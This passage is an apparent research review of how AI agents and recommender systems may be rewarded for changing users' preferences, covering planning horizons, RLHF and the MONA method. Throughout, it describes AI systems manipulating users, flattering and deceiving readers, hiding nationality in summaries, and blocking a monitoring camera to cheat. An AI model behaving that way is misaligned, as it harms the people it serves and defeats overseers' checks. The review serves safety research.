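Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was the better one. In the paper example, the person would be glad because working on the paper really was the better choice. Gladness stops being good evidence when it has another source, such as misleading information, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

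A person's later approval is informative only as long as it depends on whether things went well. If the agent can get approval more easily in some other way, maximising it will favour that way, and the approval will then be much weaker evidence of how well the agent served the person.

### When the choice creates the judge

Policymakers face a similar problem with nudges, such as reminders and default settings, which steer people's choices without removing any options. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) examines a test he proposed with the economist Richard Thaler, that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. The test works well for Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine. Even before his doctor started texting him reminders, he wanted to take it, and he is glad of the reminders now.

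Mary's case is harder. She is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with wide cover, she would have liked it just as much. Thomas is unsure about an operation and follows the advice of his doctor, who stresses what he could lose by deciding otherwise. He would have followed the opposite advice if the doctor had presented it in the same way. Mary will approve of her default and Thomas of his doctor's advice, whichever option each is given.

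Sunstein accepts that the test can't choose between the two outcomes in such cases. Someone has to assess people's welfare directly or find out what informed people actively choose. But he argues that the test still rules out some interventions. In his example, an employer redesigns its cafeteria so that salad is the easiest food to reach, and a customer switches from high-calorie meals to salad and likes it. If she had disliked it, the redesign would have failed the test. Sunstein admits that it may not be entirely comforting if planners can pass the test by changing people's preferences, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

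Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions about life-changing experiences. They call the test indeterminate when people might be happy with their choice either way. They think a direct appeal to welfare may settle the matter, although whether such different lives can be compared is a serious question.

Sunstein uses the test to filter out options people would come to dislike. An agent with the final-preference objective instead searches for the option with the highest later score, so the Orwell worry is more pressing for an AI agent than for a cafeteria. An employer choosing between two cafeteria layouts is unlikely to come across one that transforms what its employees want, but a learning algorithm may try a great many ways of talking to people and keep those that leave them most grateful.

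### Asking both the earlier and the later self

Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew (2022) criticised the after-the-fact version of the test because a nudge could pass it by manipulating the person's preferences. He proposed a stricter rule of thumb, that she should agree both before and after the nudge that it benefits her. The table applies this rule to several cases. Approval means that she prefers what the agent or planner does to inaction.

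| Case | Earlier self approves | Later self approves |
|---|---|---|
| Luke receives reminders to take his medicine | Yes | Yes |
| A system turns natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes |
| An assistant pushes Derek into poetry | Yes | No |
| Vivid warnings stop Jonathan from phoning while he drives | No | Yes |
| A system keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist | Yes | Yes |

The rule correctly permits Luke's reminders and forbids what happens to natural Bob and to Derek. It also allows much useful help, because many people would like to be steered away from their bad habits. In what he calls a preliminary test, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% agreed that they did.

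A rule that lets people veto changes to their preferences can be too strict. Sunstein gives the example of Jonathan, a driver who liked making calls on his way to work and now can't imagine why anyone would. If he had had a veto, the warnings about the danger would never have reached him. A tutor would have the same trouble with a child who doesn't yet like algebra. One could ask instead what Jonathan would have thought beforehand if he had understood the danger, but then someone has to decide what counts as understanding it.

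The last row of the table shows that the rule can also be too lax. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, he approves of further exposure beforehand, and because the exposure keeps him as he is, he also approves afterwards. Left alone, he would have returned to his natural state and objected, but the rule doesn't count that objection because the exposure keeps him from reaching that state. Carroll and colleagues describe their own condition, unambiguous desirability, as a generalisation of Pettigrew's. It requires the policy to be at least as good as inaction under every preference state the person could reach, so the objection Bob would have in his natural state would rule out the exposure.

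The rule also misses objections that arise between the earlier and later verdicts. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food. She approves of this when she makes the resolution and may be grateful the morning after a refusal, but she is furious on the evening itself. An assistant that considered only her earlier and later views would override her objection that evening. This is presumably what she wanted when she made the resolution, but overriding her needs a better justification than the fact that the rule leaves out her view at the time.

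The rule has to apply to the whole run as well as to each step. Suppose Bob's views lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and he accepts any one-point move, both before and after it. Ten such moves would take him from 0 to 10 with his approval at every step, even if at 0 he would have been appalled by the person he would become at 10.

### Feedback after reading an answer

People who give feedback on language models usually read one or two complete answers before judging. If an answer changes a reader's preferences, she judges it by the changed ones. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues consider the standard form of RLHF similar to the final-preference objective. On their reading, each token (a word or word fragment that the model produces) is a step, the answer is a run, and θ_H is the reader's preference state when she reaches the end. They suggest that this may help to explain why language models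 flatter and deceive, since flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts can all make the reader more inclined to choose the answer.

Which objective the training resembles depends on when people give their ratings. If a chatbot's user rates every reply as it arrives, and developers train the model to maximise the total over the conversation, the training objective is close to the real-time one. If she gives a single rating at the end, it is close to the final-preference one. A designer who changes when users give ratings could therefore change which kind of influence on users the training rewards.

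The comparison is inexact in several ways. Most importantly, the judge is often a paid annotator rather than the user. Training then rewards influence over the annotator, who reads an answer about somebody else's divorce or tax return and doesn't live with the consequences. The same tactics may well work on users, but that is a further claim about how the model's behavior generalizes.

Carroll and colleagues must also assume that each annotator is in the same preference state before reading each answer. Their model then scores each answer using the preference state that answer produces. A real annotator who compares two answers has read both, and so chooses with preferences influenced by both. This could weaken the incentive, since a frank answer may expose the flattery in the other one.

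They also concede that applying the idea of preference change to every token is a stretch. If the whole answer counts as one action, the same training looks like an objective that covers only the next step. Developers also pool ratings from many people in many states of mind, so the resulting reward function may not match anyone's final preferences. The comparison supports, at most, the claim that this kind of training rewards a favourable verdict regardless of how the model obtained it.

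When developers train a model on user ratings, the people who judge the model are also the people it influences, which creates an incentive to manipulate them. Williams and Carroll ran an early test of this incentive in 2024, and their models learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users. They discuss two remedies that might seem promising, continued safety training and using other language models to filter out problematic outputs during training. Both require a person or model to recognise manipulation from the text, which is hard when the trained model behaves well with nearly everyone.

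That experiment used simulated users and the language models available at the time. Han and colleagues later reported pressure towards reward hacking in a live product, but their work isn't specifically about manipulation.

### Better information or different values

Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a shopper that a laptop will run her video-editing software. She is pleased and rates the answer 9 out of 10. If she had rated it after a week of crashes, she would have given it a 2. An honest answer, that no laptop in her price range can run the software, might have received a 6 either time. The honest answer would therefore get the higher rating only if she waited to rate it.

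*RLHS* (2025) turns this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators base their feedback on a simulated account of what happened after the advice. The researchers compared the method with ordinary RLHF, which relied on immediate feedback, in simulations of three tasks where an AI acts as a consultant. They also ran experiments with people. Hindsight significantly improved how well the advice served users, and their satisfaction remained high. The researchers also found some evidence that the benefits carried over from one task to another. They caution that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

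This is good evidence that later feedback can correct false beliefs. Before and after buying a laptop, the shopper wanted one that could run her software. The crashes changed only her belief about whether she had one. Alice's case may differ. If the dinner assistant misled her about the risks of fast food, accurate information about her health should lower the 8 she now gives it. If she has simply stopped minding the risks, her rating will stay at 8, and hindsight won't correct it.

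An evaluator who read a simulated account of Alice's month would see the reassurance, the burgers and Alice's contentment at the end. The evaluator could approve because Alice is content or disapprove because Alice had resolved to eat better, and the account wouldn't determine which standard to use. But the evaluator has an advantage over the later Alice, because she learns what happened without living through it, so the assistant hasn't had a month to change her values. In this respect, simulated hindsight is closer to informing the earlier Alice than to consulting the later one.

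That protection has a drawback, because some of what a later self knows is hard to learn from a description. A simulated account of parenthood can list the sleepless nights and include the parents' reports that they are happy, but a childless reader may still not understand what they are happy about. If she rejects their verdict, she may be resisting a distortion of her values, or she may have failed to understand what makes parenthood good for them.

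Bob's case shows that beliefs and values can be hard to separate in practice. A conspiracy theory is a set of false beliefs, so better information should lead him to give it up. But if becoming a conspiracy theorist has also changed whom he trusts, he will dismiss the correction as part of the plot. Developers could then show him exactly what the system had done to him and still receive a score of 100.

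## Does a shorter or longer planning horizon remove the incentive to change preferences?

The objectives so far differ mainly in whose preferences they count. Designers can also change the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up its reward. This seems to require no view about which preferences matter, but researchers have given opposite advice about it. Some recommend short horizons, so that an agent gains nothing from the later effects of its influence. Others have lengthened the horizon to stop a system from misleading people for a quick reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that both can be right, because a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the agent time to gain more reward from influence than it gave up to exert it, but also counts the long-run harm of that influence in the total.

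### What a longer horizon adds

In the example of Alice's dinners, the assistant earns 1 point an evening for the three evenings it takes to soothe her worries, then 8 an evening for fast food. Healthy dinners earn 5 every evening. If the assistant trains on runs of one or two evenings, it can't finish soothing her, so it can't discover the benefit. In runs of six evenings it can finish, but this plan earns only 27 points, against 30 for healthy dinners. The two plans tie at seven evenings, and from eight onward soothing her earns more. A horizon of six evenings or fewer would therefore remove this incentive.

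Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive for influence that takes effect and is rewarded immediately. Suppose the reader in the clickbait example rates clickbait at 12 and news at 10 while she trusts her feed. One exposure to clickbait leaves her permanently disillusioned, after which she rates clickbait at 0 and news at 2. Over a single step, clickbait scores higher, 12 to 10. Over ten steps, a feed that opens with clickbait and then shows news scores 12 + 9 × 2 = 30, while one that shows only news scores 100. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by Chen, report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that it tested the idea successfully.

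The longer horizon helps here only because the harm eventually lowers the reader's ratings. If clickbait had made her less critical, so that she rated it at 15 from then on, a longer horizon would have increased the incentive to show it.

A real recommender can influence people in many ways at once, and some take longer than others. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose designers lengthen its planning horizon to get rid of clickbait. The longer horizon gives the system an incentive to foster addiction, which takes more time to develop.

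Influence that a person would welcome can also take time to pay off. The child who rates an algebra lesson at −1 and a game at 2 would rate lessons at 6 after the first ten. An agent that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will teach her algebra only if its horizon is at least eighteen sessions. A horizon short enough to keep an agent from soothing Alice would also keep it from teaching the child algebra, because a short horizon rules out influence that pays off late, regardless of whether the person would accept it.

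### The long-horizon theorem

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in one class of cases, a long enough horizon always makes influence optimal under the real-time objective. Each case is deterministic and has finitely many situations and two preference states, an original one and a shifted one. The person enters the shifted state only if the agent takes an influencing action in a particular situation that it can reach, and she can never return to the original state.

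Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step when the agent follows policy π from situation s with the person in preference state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) · U_RT(first h steps).

Let s′ be the situation just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π,

r̄(π, s′, θ_shifted) > max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_original),

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never shifts the person. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences her.

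The reason is that an agent can take the shortest route to the influencing situation, shift the person's preferences, and then follow π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so the agent loses at most some fixed amount C. Afterwards it gains an average of g per step over the best agent that doesn't influence her. Its advantage over h steps is therefore roughly g·h − C, which is positive once h is large enough. The averages exist because a fixed policy in a finite system without chance eventually repeats itself.

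(The published proof treats the non-influencing policies as a finite set, which omits policies that depend on the time step. The result survives, because a long run through a finite system consists almost entirely of loops, and no loop that leaves the person alone can beat the best average.)

Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories follows the same pattern, losing 110 points at the first step and gaining 90 at each later one. But the theorem doesn't cover even Bob, because he returns to his natural state after one step without exposure. Nor does it cover real people, who have more than two preference states, respond unpredictably and sometimes change back, though its conclusion may well hold for many of them.

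The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. If influence loses 1,000 points at first and then gains a hundredth of a point per step, it takes 100,000 steps to make up the loss. Discounting can prevent the gains from ever making up the loss. In an endless run where each step counts γ times as much as the one before, converting Bob scores higher than inaction only when γ is above 0.55. The condition also compares the scores of two different selves, and, as with the earlier problem, nobody may know whether those scores are on the same scale.

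### An incentive that comes and goes

If the benefits of influence fade, a longer horizon can first create an incentive to change preferences and then remove it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses between inaction and influence at the start and must keep to that choice. The person's original self gives each step of inaction 1 point and each step of influence −10. Two steps of influence shift her preferences. Her shifted self then gives influence 11 − s points at step s, counting from step 0, so her scores start at 9 and fall by 1 each step.

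Inaction earns H points over H steps. For H above 2, influence earns

−20 + Σ (11 − t), summed from t = 2 to t = H − 1, which equals −H²/2 + 23H/2 − 41.

| Horizon (H) | Inaction | Influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Inaction |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |
| 20 | 20 | −11 | Inaction |

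Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. (This range follows the paper's worked text. Its summary table gives the reward as 10 − s, which would make influence strictly better only from 7 to 12, with ties at 6 and 13.) A developer who checked the agent at horizons of 5 and 20 would find no incentive at either and might wrongly assume there was none in between.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shifted self's scores keep falling and her long-run average never exceeds the original self's. When the two averages are equal, the optimal choice can keep switching as the horizon grows, though Carroll and colleagues consider this very unlikely in practice. They construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and inaction for every even one. Left alone, the person alternates between steps worth almost nothing and steps worth 2, while influence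 gives her 1 at every step.

### Episode length and planning depth

"Horizon" can mean the length of an episode, after which the run ends, or how many steps ahead an agent plans before each action in a run that continues. In the second case, the agent finds the best plan for the next H steps, takes only the plan's first action, and then plans again.

In the clickbait example, the best policy for a ten-step episode is to show news nine times and clickbait at the last step, when it can no longer lower later ratings. This scores 102 points, against 100 for showing only news. Lengthening the episode therefore delays the clickbait but does not eliminate it. An agent that makes a new ten-step plan at every step also puts clickbait last in each plan, but it only carries out the first action, which is to show news, so the reader keeps her trust.

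A news feed has no obvious last step, so planning depth may describe it better. But if developers train it on separate browsing sessions and score it only on what happens within each one, it has an incentive to mislead the user just before she leaves.

Planning depth can also change which of a person's preferences count. Under the initial-preference objective, an agent with one long episode pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because it judges every outcome by his initial desire to be a poet. An agent that replans, treating each new moment as the start, also pushes him at first. But once he is unhappy, it judges its next plan by his present preferences and stops encouraging him.

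### Agents that look one step ahead

The extreme case is the myopic objective, which makes the agent maximise only the immediate reward,

E[ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

at each step t. This avoids several of the earlier failures. The myopic assistant doesn't soothe Alice, since a healthy dinner earns more tonight. It also leaves alone the person whose two selves both opposed being influenced, because inaction earns 5 more points than influence in either state.

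The agent does nothing for natural Bob, so it won't convert him. But if something else turns him into influenced Bob, the agent keeps him that way by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. It also pushes Derek into poetry, because he still wants to be a poet when it acts.

A myopic agent can gradually change people's preferences even if it gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) note that any recommender will have some influence on users' preferences. A myopic recommender plans only one step ahead, but the effects of one recommendation can carry over to the next.

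### How retraining can restore the long horizon

A recommender that picks the item with the highest predicted score may not be myopic, because the score may be a prediction of something long-term, such as how much the user will watch in the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 system as an example. They show that if developers repeatedly deploy such a recommender, collect new data and retrain the predictor, the recommender can converge on the policy that full reinforcement learning would find.

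Bob's scores show how this happens. Suppose every session has three steps and starts with Bob in his natural state. For each action, the recommender predicts his total score for the rest of the session, and it takes the action with the higher total. At first it does nothing, except for occasional random exposures that provide data.

1. In the first batch of data, the system usually stops after a random exposure. Exposing natural Bob at the start then leads to scores of −100, −100 and 10, for a total of −190, while inaction earns 30. So the retrained recommender still leaves natural Bob alone. But the data also include a few repeated exposures, which show that influenced Bob gives higher totals if the exposures continue. With one step left, for instance, he gives 100 for another exposure and −100 for none.
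2. The retrained recommender therefore keeps exposing Bob whenever he is already influenced. In the second batch, a random exposure at the start leads to −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100. That beats 30, so after the next retraining the recommender converts Bob at the start of every session.

Each round of data measures the long-run results of the current policy, and each retraining uses those results to improve the policy, although the program never compares plans. This is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender may be the longest horizon of any metric it predicts.

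Convergence requires accurate predictions and, in the example, enough random exposures to reveal what would happen. Carroll and colleagues add that real users and content keep changing, and that recommenders often filter and reorder items after scoring them. It is unknown how much this weakens the effect in practice.

Some developers deliberately make a single improvement of this kind. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that estimates the long-run value of recommendations under the existing policy, then modifies the policy once to increase that value. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes how developers at Spotify optimised one component of the recommender for outcomes over months. It reports that a small change had a substantial effect, in a field where myopic optimisation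 is often the norm, but warns that measuring long-run outcomes can become cripplingly difficult. That difficulty may currently limit long-horizon influence more than any deliberate safeguard does.

Selection among systems can have a similar effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) discusses population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, as in the earlier simulation of path-specific scoring. Even if each learner optimises only its next reward, the procedure will copy learners that raise their later scores by making users easier to please.

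### Foresight from an overseer

A one-step tutor would never teach the child algebra. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to recover such far-sighted behaviour without rewarding the agent for what happens later. The name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's actual consequences. If a parent gives an algebra lesson 5 points of approval and a game none, the lesson scores −1 + 5 = 4 against 2 for the game, and a one-step tutor will teach it.

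Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Soothing Alice for three evenings in order to sell her burgers later has this structure. They tested the method in three settings, none of which involved changing preferences:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but overly simple tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
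- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summaries alone. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide nationality in its wording, while MONA's decisions didn't depend on it.
- An agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. With a long horizon, it learned to block a camera and push in two. With MONA it didn't, and lengthening the optimisation horizon brought the cheating back.

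The comparisons in the two language-model settings are informative because both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier choices.

Those experiments don't establish how well MONA works when the approval comes from a learned model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in the grid setting. In the data released with the original experiments, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned one, his best run also showed no cheating, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has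 had little chance to learn how to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Can the agent influence the approver?

MONA removes only part of the incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. Using causal influence diagrams, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on its present reward and approval, but none on later situations or rewards. If Alice approves her own assistant's actions, the assistant gains nothing tonight by making her easier to please next week, but it does gain by describing tonight's burger in whatever way wins her approval. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent such single-step manipulation, including flattery. A description that wins her over tonight may also change what she wants tomorrow, and she will then approve the next action based on those changed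 preferences.

They recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. That limits what an agent can do in a single step, but the overseer may still miss changes that are tiny at each step but large over a year. If Alice's doctor were the overseer instead of Alice, changing Alice would no longer directly change the overseer, although the assistant could still try to persuade the doctor.

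The protection also weakens if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of a model made from each summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed model responded to it. Similarly, if the doctor's approval came from a model trained on how contented earlier patients were after a month, a one-step assistant could learn to soothe Alice because soothing had made those patients contented. Repeated retraining would then bring back the long horizon, as it did for Bob's recommender.

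This conflicts with the case for hindsight feedback, which improved advice by showing evaluators a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight addresses single-step flattery, but argue that for future superhuman systems it is safer to rely on foresight and handle single-step problems by other means. A drawback of foresight is that an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

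The overseer must also decide which changes in Alice to approve. A healthy dinner earns 5 points tonight and reassurance earns 1, so the assistant would reassure her instead if the overseer's approval added more than 4 points to reassurance. An overseer who believed that Alice would be happier without her worries might well add that much.

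## How have researchers modelled the effect of recommendations on a user's tastes?

In the earlier examples, we assumed that one exposure converts Bob and that three evenings of reassurance end Alice's worry. To predict what a real recommender does to its users, researchers need a general rule for how tastes respond to what people see. They have proposed several, which differ even on whether the same article would win a reader over or drive her away.

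### Liking more of what one likes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user by a vector p and an item by a vector q, both of length 1. Each coordinate stands for a feature such as a genre. The product p·q is her affinity for the item, which she reveals through ratings or viewing time. After she consumes the item, her preferences become

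p̃ = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1.

The number η measures how impressionable she is. She moves towards an item she likes (p·q is positive) and away from one she dislikes (p·q is negative), a pattern called biased assimilation.

Suppose the two coordinates are sport and music, and a user starts at (0.6, 0.8), so she likes both but prefers music. Her feed shows only sport, and η is 1. Her affinity for the first video is 0.6, so p̃ is (1.2, 0.8), which rescales to (0.83, 0.55). The second video moves her to (0.95, 0.32) and the third to (0.99, 0.16). She now likes sport almost as much as possible and has lost most of her liking for music. If she had started out disliking sport, at (−0.6, 0.8), the same three videos would have moved her to (−0.99, 0.16).

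Under this rule, a recommender gains little from learning a user's initial tastes. Compared with a perfect affinity of 1 at every step, the sport-only feed loses about 0.64 points in total, however long it runs, and a music-only feed loses about 0.29. Finding out that she preferred music therefore adds only about a third of a point. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss is bounded for any single item recommended repeatedly, provided she likes it at all to begin with. This reward is the real-time objective, and a recommender can easily do well on it by changing the user's tastes instead of learning them.

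The rule also has implications for polarisation. Hązła and colleagues, whose work Dean and Morgenstern build on, found that a population almost surely splits into two opposed camps if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. Personalisation prevents this split because each user converges on her own item. But if a feed has twenty items and keeps showing each of a thousand users her initial favourite, at most twenty tastes remain. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse".

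### Holding a user's tastes still

They then replace the reward with p_t·p_0, which is highest when the user's present preferences match her initial ones. They call this goal non-manipulation. Showing her the closest available item doesn't achieve it, because her preferences drift until they match that item and then stay there, so the loss grows in proportion to time.

A random mixture can do better. Suppose one item lies 30 degrees to one side of her taste and another lies 30 degrees to the other side. If the feed shows each half the time, their pulls cancel on average. In general, the designer looks for probabilities α_i that make p_0 the dominant eigenvector of the matrix

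Σ α_i q_i q_iᵀ,

which is the direction in which the mixture pulls most strongly. Such probabilities don't always exist. With only pure sport and pure music to show, no mixture would steer the user back to (0.6, 0.8).

Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of time when the items are varied enough. The proof assumes that η shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + s), where s is a constant, so the user becomes steadily less impressionable. If η stays constant, her preferences never settle. The bound is also loose. The quantity 1 − (p_t·p_0)² can never exceed 1, but the bound on it, 4e²(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t), falls below 1 only once t is almost thirty times s.

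The recommender also needs p_0, the user's starting taste, but each item it shows to estimate p_0 slightly changes the user's tastes. Dean and Morgenstern show that exact ratings determine p_0, at least locally, once the items shown cover every dimension. They leave an algorithm for noisy ratings to later work.

### Interest that grows without limit

That model rescales lengths at every step, so they can't grow. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the user a separate interest μ(a) in each item a, which can be any positive or negative number. The user's interests are weakly degenerate if they stray arbitrarily far from where they began, and strongly degenerate if they also never come back.

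In the simplest case, the feed shows one item again and again, and

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k) μ_t + b.

If k is between −2 and 0, a user's interest settles at −b/k. If k is below −2, it swings back and forth more and more widely. If k is positive, it moves away from −b/k exponentially. For example, with k = 0.1 and b = −0.1, the tipping point is 1. A user who starts at 1.2 reaches about 4.5 after thirty showings, while one who starts at 0.8 falls to about −2.5.

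Jiang and colleagues extend this to users whose responses are partly random. Apart from a continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only a threshold above which the user's interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. An interest that goes up or down by one point on each coin flip meets this condition, even though nothing reinforces it. Strong degeneracy is better evidence of a feedback loop because it also requires that steps be limited in size and that interest drift upward on average when it is very high and downward when it is very low.

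In one simulation, a recommender showed a user five items from a pool of 100. Clicking on an item changed her interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changed her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. A recommender that knew her interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard learning algorithms that sometimes try less familiar items. Random recommendations took the longest, but they also led to extremes eventually.

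A little random exploration by the well-informed recommender sped up the process, because it uncovered items that reinforced themselves faster than the ones it currently ranked highest. More exploration slowed the process down again.

Adding new items to the pool was the more dependable remedy. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the recommender can cap how many times it shows each item. The paper argues that with slower growth some item must be shown infinitely many times, but strictly it follows only that no fixed cap can hold. Random recommendations stopped the drift even with slower growth, while the recommender that always picked the user's current favourites drove her interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

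This remedy depends on treating items as independent. A platform can offer a new conspiracy video every minute, but if Bob is interested in conspiracy theories in general, those videos don't add a new topic to the pool.

### A reader and her news feed

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader with an opinion o between −1 and 1. Each article takes a side, p = 1 or p = −1, and her opinion becomes

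o_{t+1} = α o_0 + β o_t + γ p_t,

where the three weights add up to 1. They stand for her original prejudice, her memory and the news. She clicks with probability ½ + ½ o p, so she clicks more on articles she agrees with. The recommender usually shows the side with the better click rate so far, and shows the other side with probability ε.

In one of their simulations, the weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15, ε is 0.05, and the reader starts at 0.3. Their formulas give these long-run averages:

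| What the feed mostly shows | Her opinion | Articles she clicks on |
|---|---|---|
| Positive articles | 0.60 | 77% |
| Negative articles | −0.30 | 64% |
| Both sides equally, at random | 0.15 | 50% |

A few early clicks can determine which side the recommender favours, so the same reader can end up on either side. For readers with strong enough prejudices, though, only one outcome is likely. In the simulations, most readers' opinions became more extreme, and extreme opinions brought more clicks.

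More randomness reduces the recommender's effect on opinions, but it reduces the gain in clicks even faster. For a reader who starts at 0, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 reduces the long-run shift in her opinion, in either direction, from 0.45 to 0.25. The recommender's click advantage over random articles falls from 20 percentage points to 6.

In Rossi and colleagues' model, every article pulls the reader towards its side, even if she doesn't click on it. If she is at 0.3 and sees a negative article, she moves to about 0.11. Under biased assimilation, an article she disliked would instead push her away from its side. The polarising recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained used this backlash to harden users' views by showing them opposing posts. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the same tactic would soften those views.

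*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar loop and reports an experiment on a large video recommender, in which reducing exposure to potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. This is useful evidence for reducing exposure, but engagement could rise for many reasons, so it doesn't establish that users' tastes had been changing as the model describes. Facebook's summary of the work (2021) limits the claim of amplification to certain user behaviours.

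### Three effects from psychology

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have observed in experiments. They turn three of them into equations, where π is the user's preference, v is the item and γ is the strength of the effect:

- Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often. The preference changes by γ(v − π), whatever the user thinks of the item.
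- Operant conditioning means that people repeat what turned out well. If an item is better than the user's recent average, her preference moves towards v, and if it is worse, it moves towards −v. The size of the surprise scales the step.
- Hedonic adaptation means that feelings fade back to a baseline π̄. The preference changes by γ(π̄ − π), whatever the feed shows.

Take a user whose preference for sport is −0.5, and show her one sports video with v = 1 and γ = 0.1.

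| Effect | Her preference after one video |
|---|---|
| Mere exposure | −0.35 |
| Operant conditioning, if her recent ratings averaged −0.8 | −0.46 |
| Operant conditioning, if her recent ratings averaged 0.2 | −0.53 |
| Hedonic adaptation, if her baseline is −0.5 | −0.50 |

The long-run predictions differ more. If the feed always shows the item with the highest predicted rating, a user under mere exposure settles on that item. Under operant conditioning, she likes it more and more until her expectations catch up. Then a slight disappointment starts a decline that ends in boredom, and the cycle later begins again with another item. Ratings from a real service could in principle distinguish steady enthusiasm from such cycles. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for the cycles, which could mean their equation for operant conditioning is wrong.

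The experiments behind these effects are mostly brief and very unlike using a news feed. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra look at a picture of an invented product raised its rating by about 0.2 on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display pointed out that the product was unfamiliar. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the 10-second and 60-second marks. Neither experiment shows how five years of recommendations would affect a person's tastes.

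Curmei and colleagues also criticise earlier models. They object that Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, bases its simulated users on a theory that people choose convenient preferences, without any argument that the theory applies to recommenders. They also find it implausible that users' interests have no limit in Jiang and colleagues' model. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold when interests are confined to a finite range, where degeneracy means approaching the ends of the range. In their simulation, an interest of 5 also already means a 99% chance of a click, so further growth barely changes what the user does.

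The choice of rule also affects how designers should measure success. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes have just been moving. Under mere exposure, this keeps those tastes circulating. The recommender produced higher ratings and more varied consumption than the standard method, which provably gives the best trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. A developer who relied on those two measures would prefer the system designed to change users' tastes.

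### The same random feed under five rules

Whether random recommendations are harmless depends on the rule by which a user's preferences change. Designers often consider such recommendations harmless, and Carroll and colleagues used them in 2022 as the baseline for a user's natural preferences.

| Rule | Effect of a random feed |
|---|---|
| Biased assimilation, with the same items for everyone | The population splits into two opposed camps |
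| Self-reinforcing interest, with a fixed pool (Jiang and colleagues) | Interests slowly become extreme |
| Prejudice, memory and news (Rossi and colleagues) | The reader's opinion becomes milder |
| Mere exposure | Strong tastes fade |
| Hedonic adaptation | Tastes return to their baseline |

Without evidence about which rule is roughly right, then, nobody can say whether a random feed would calm users or polarise them.

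### What has anyone checked against real users?

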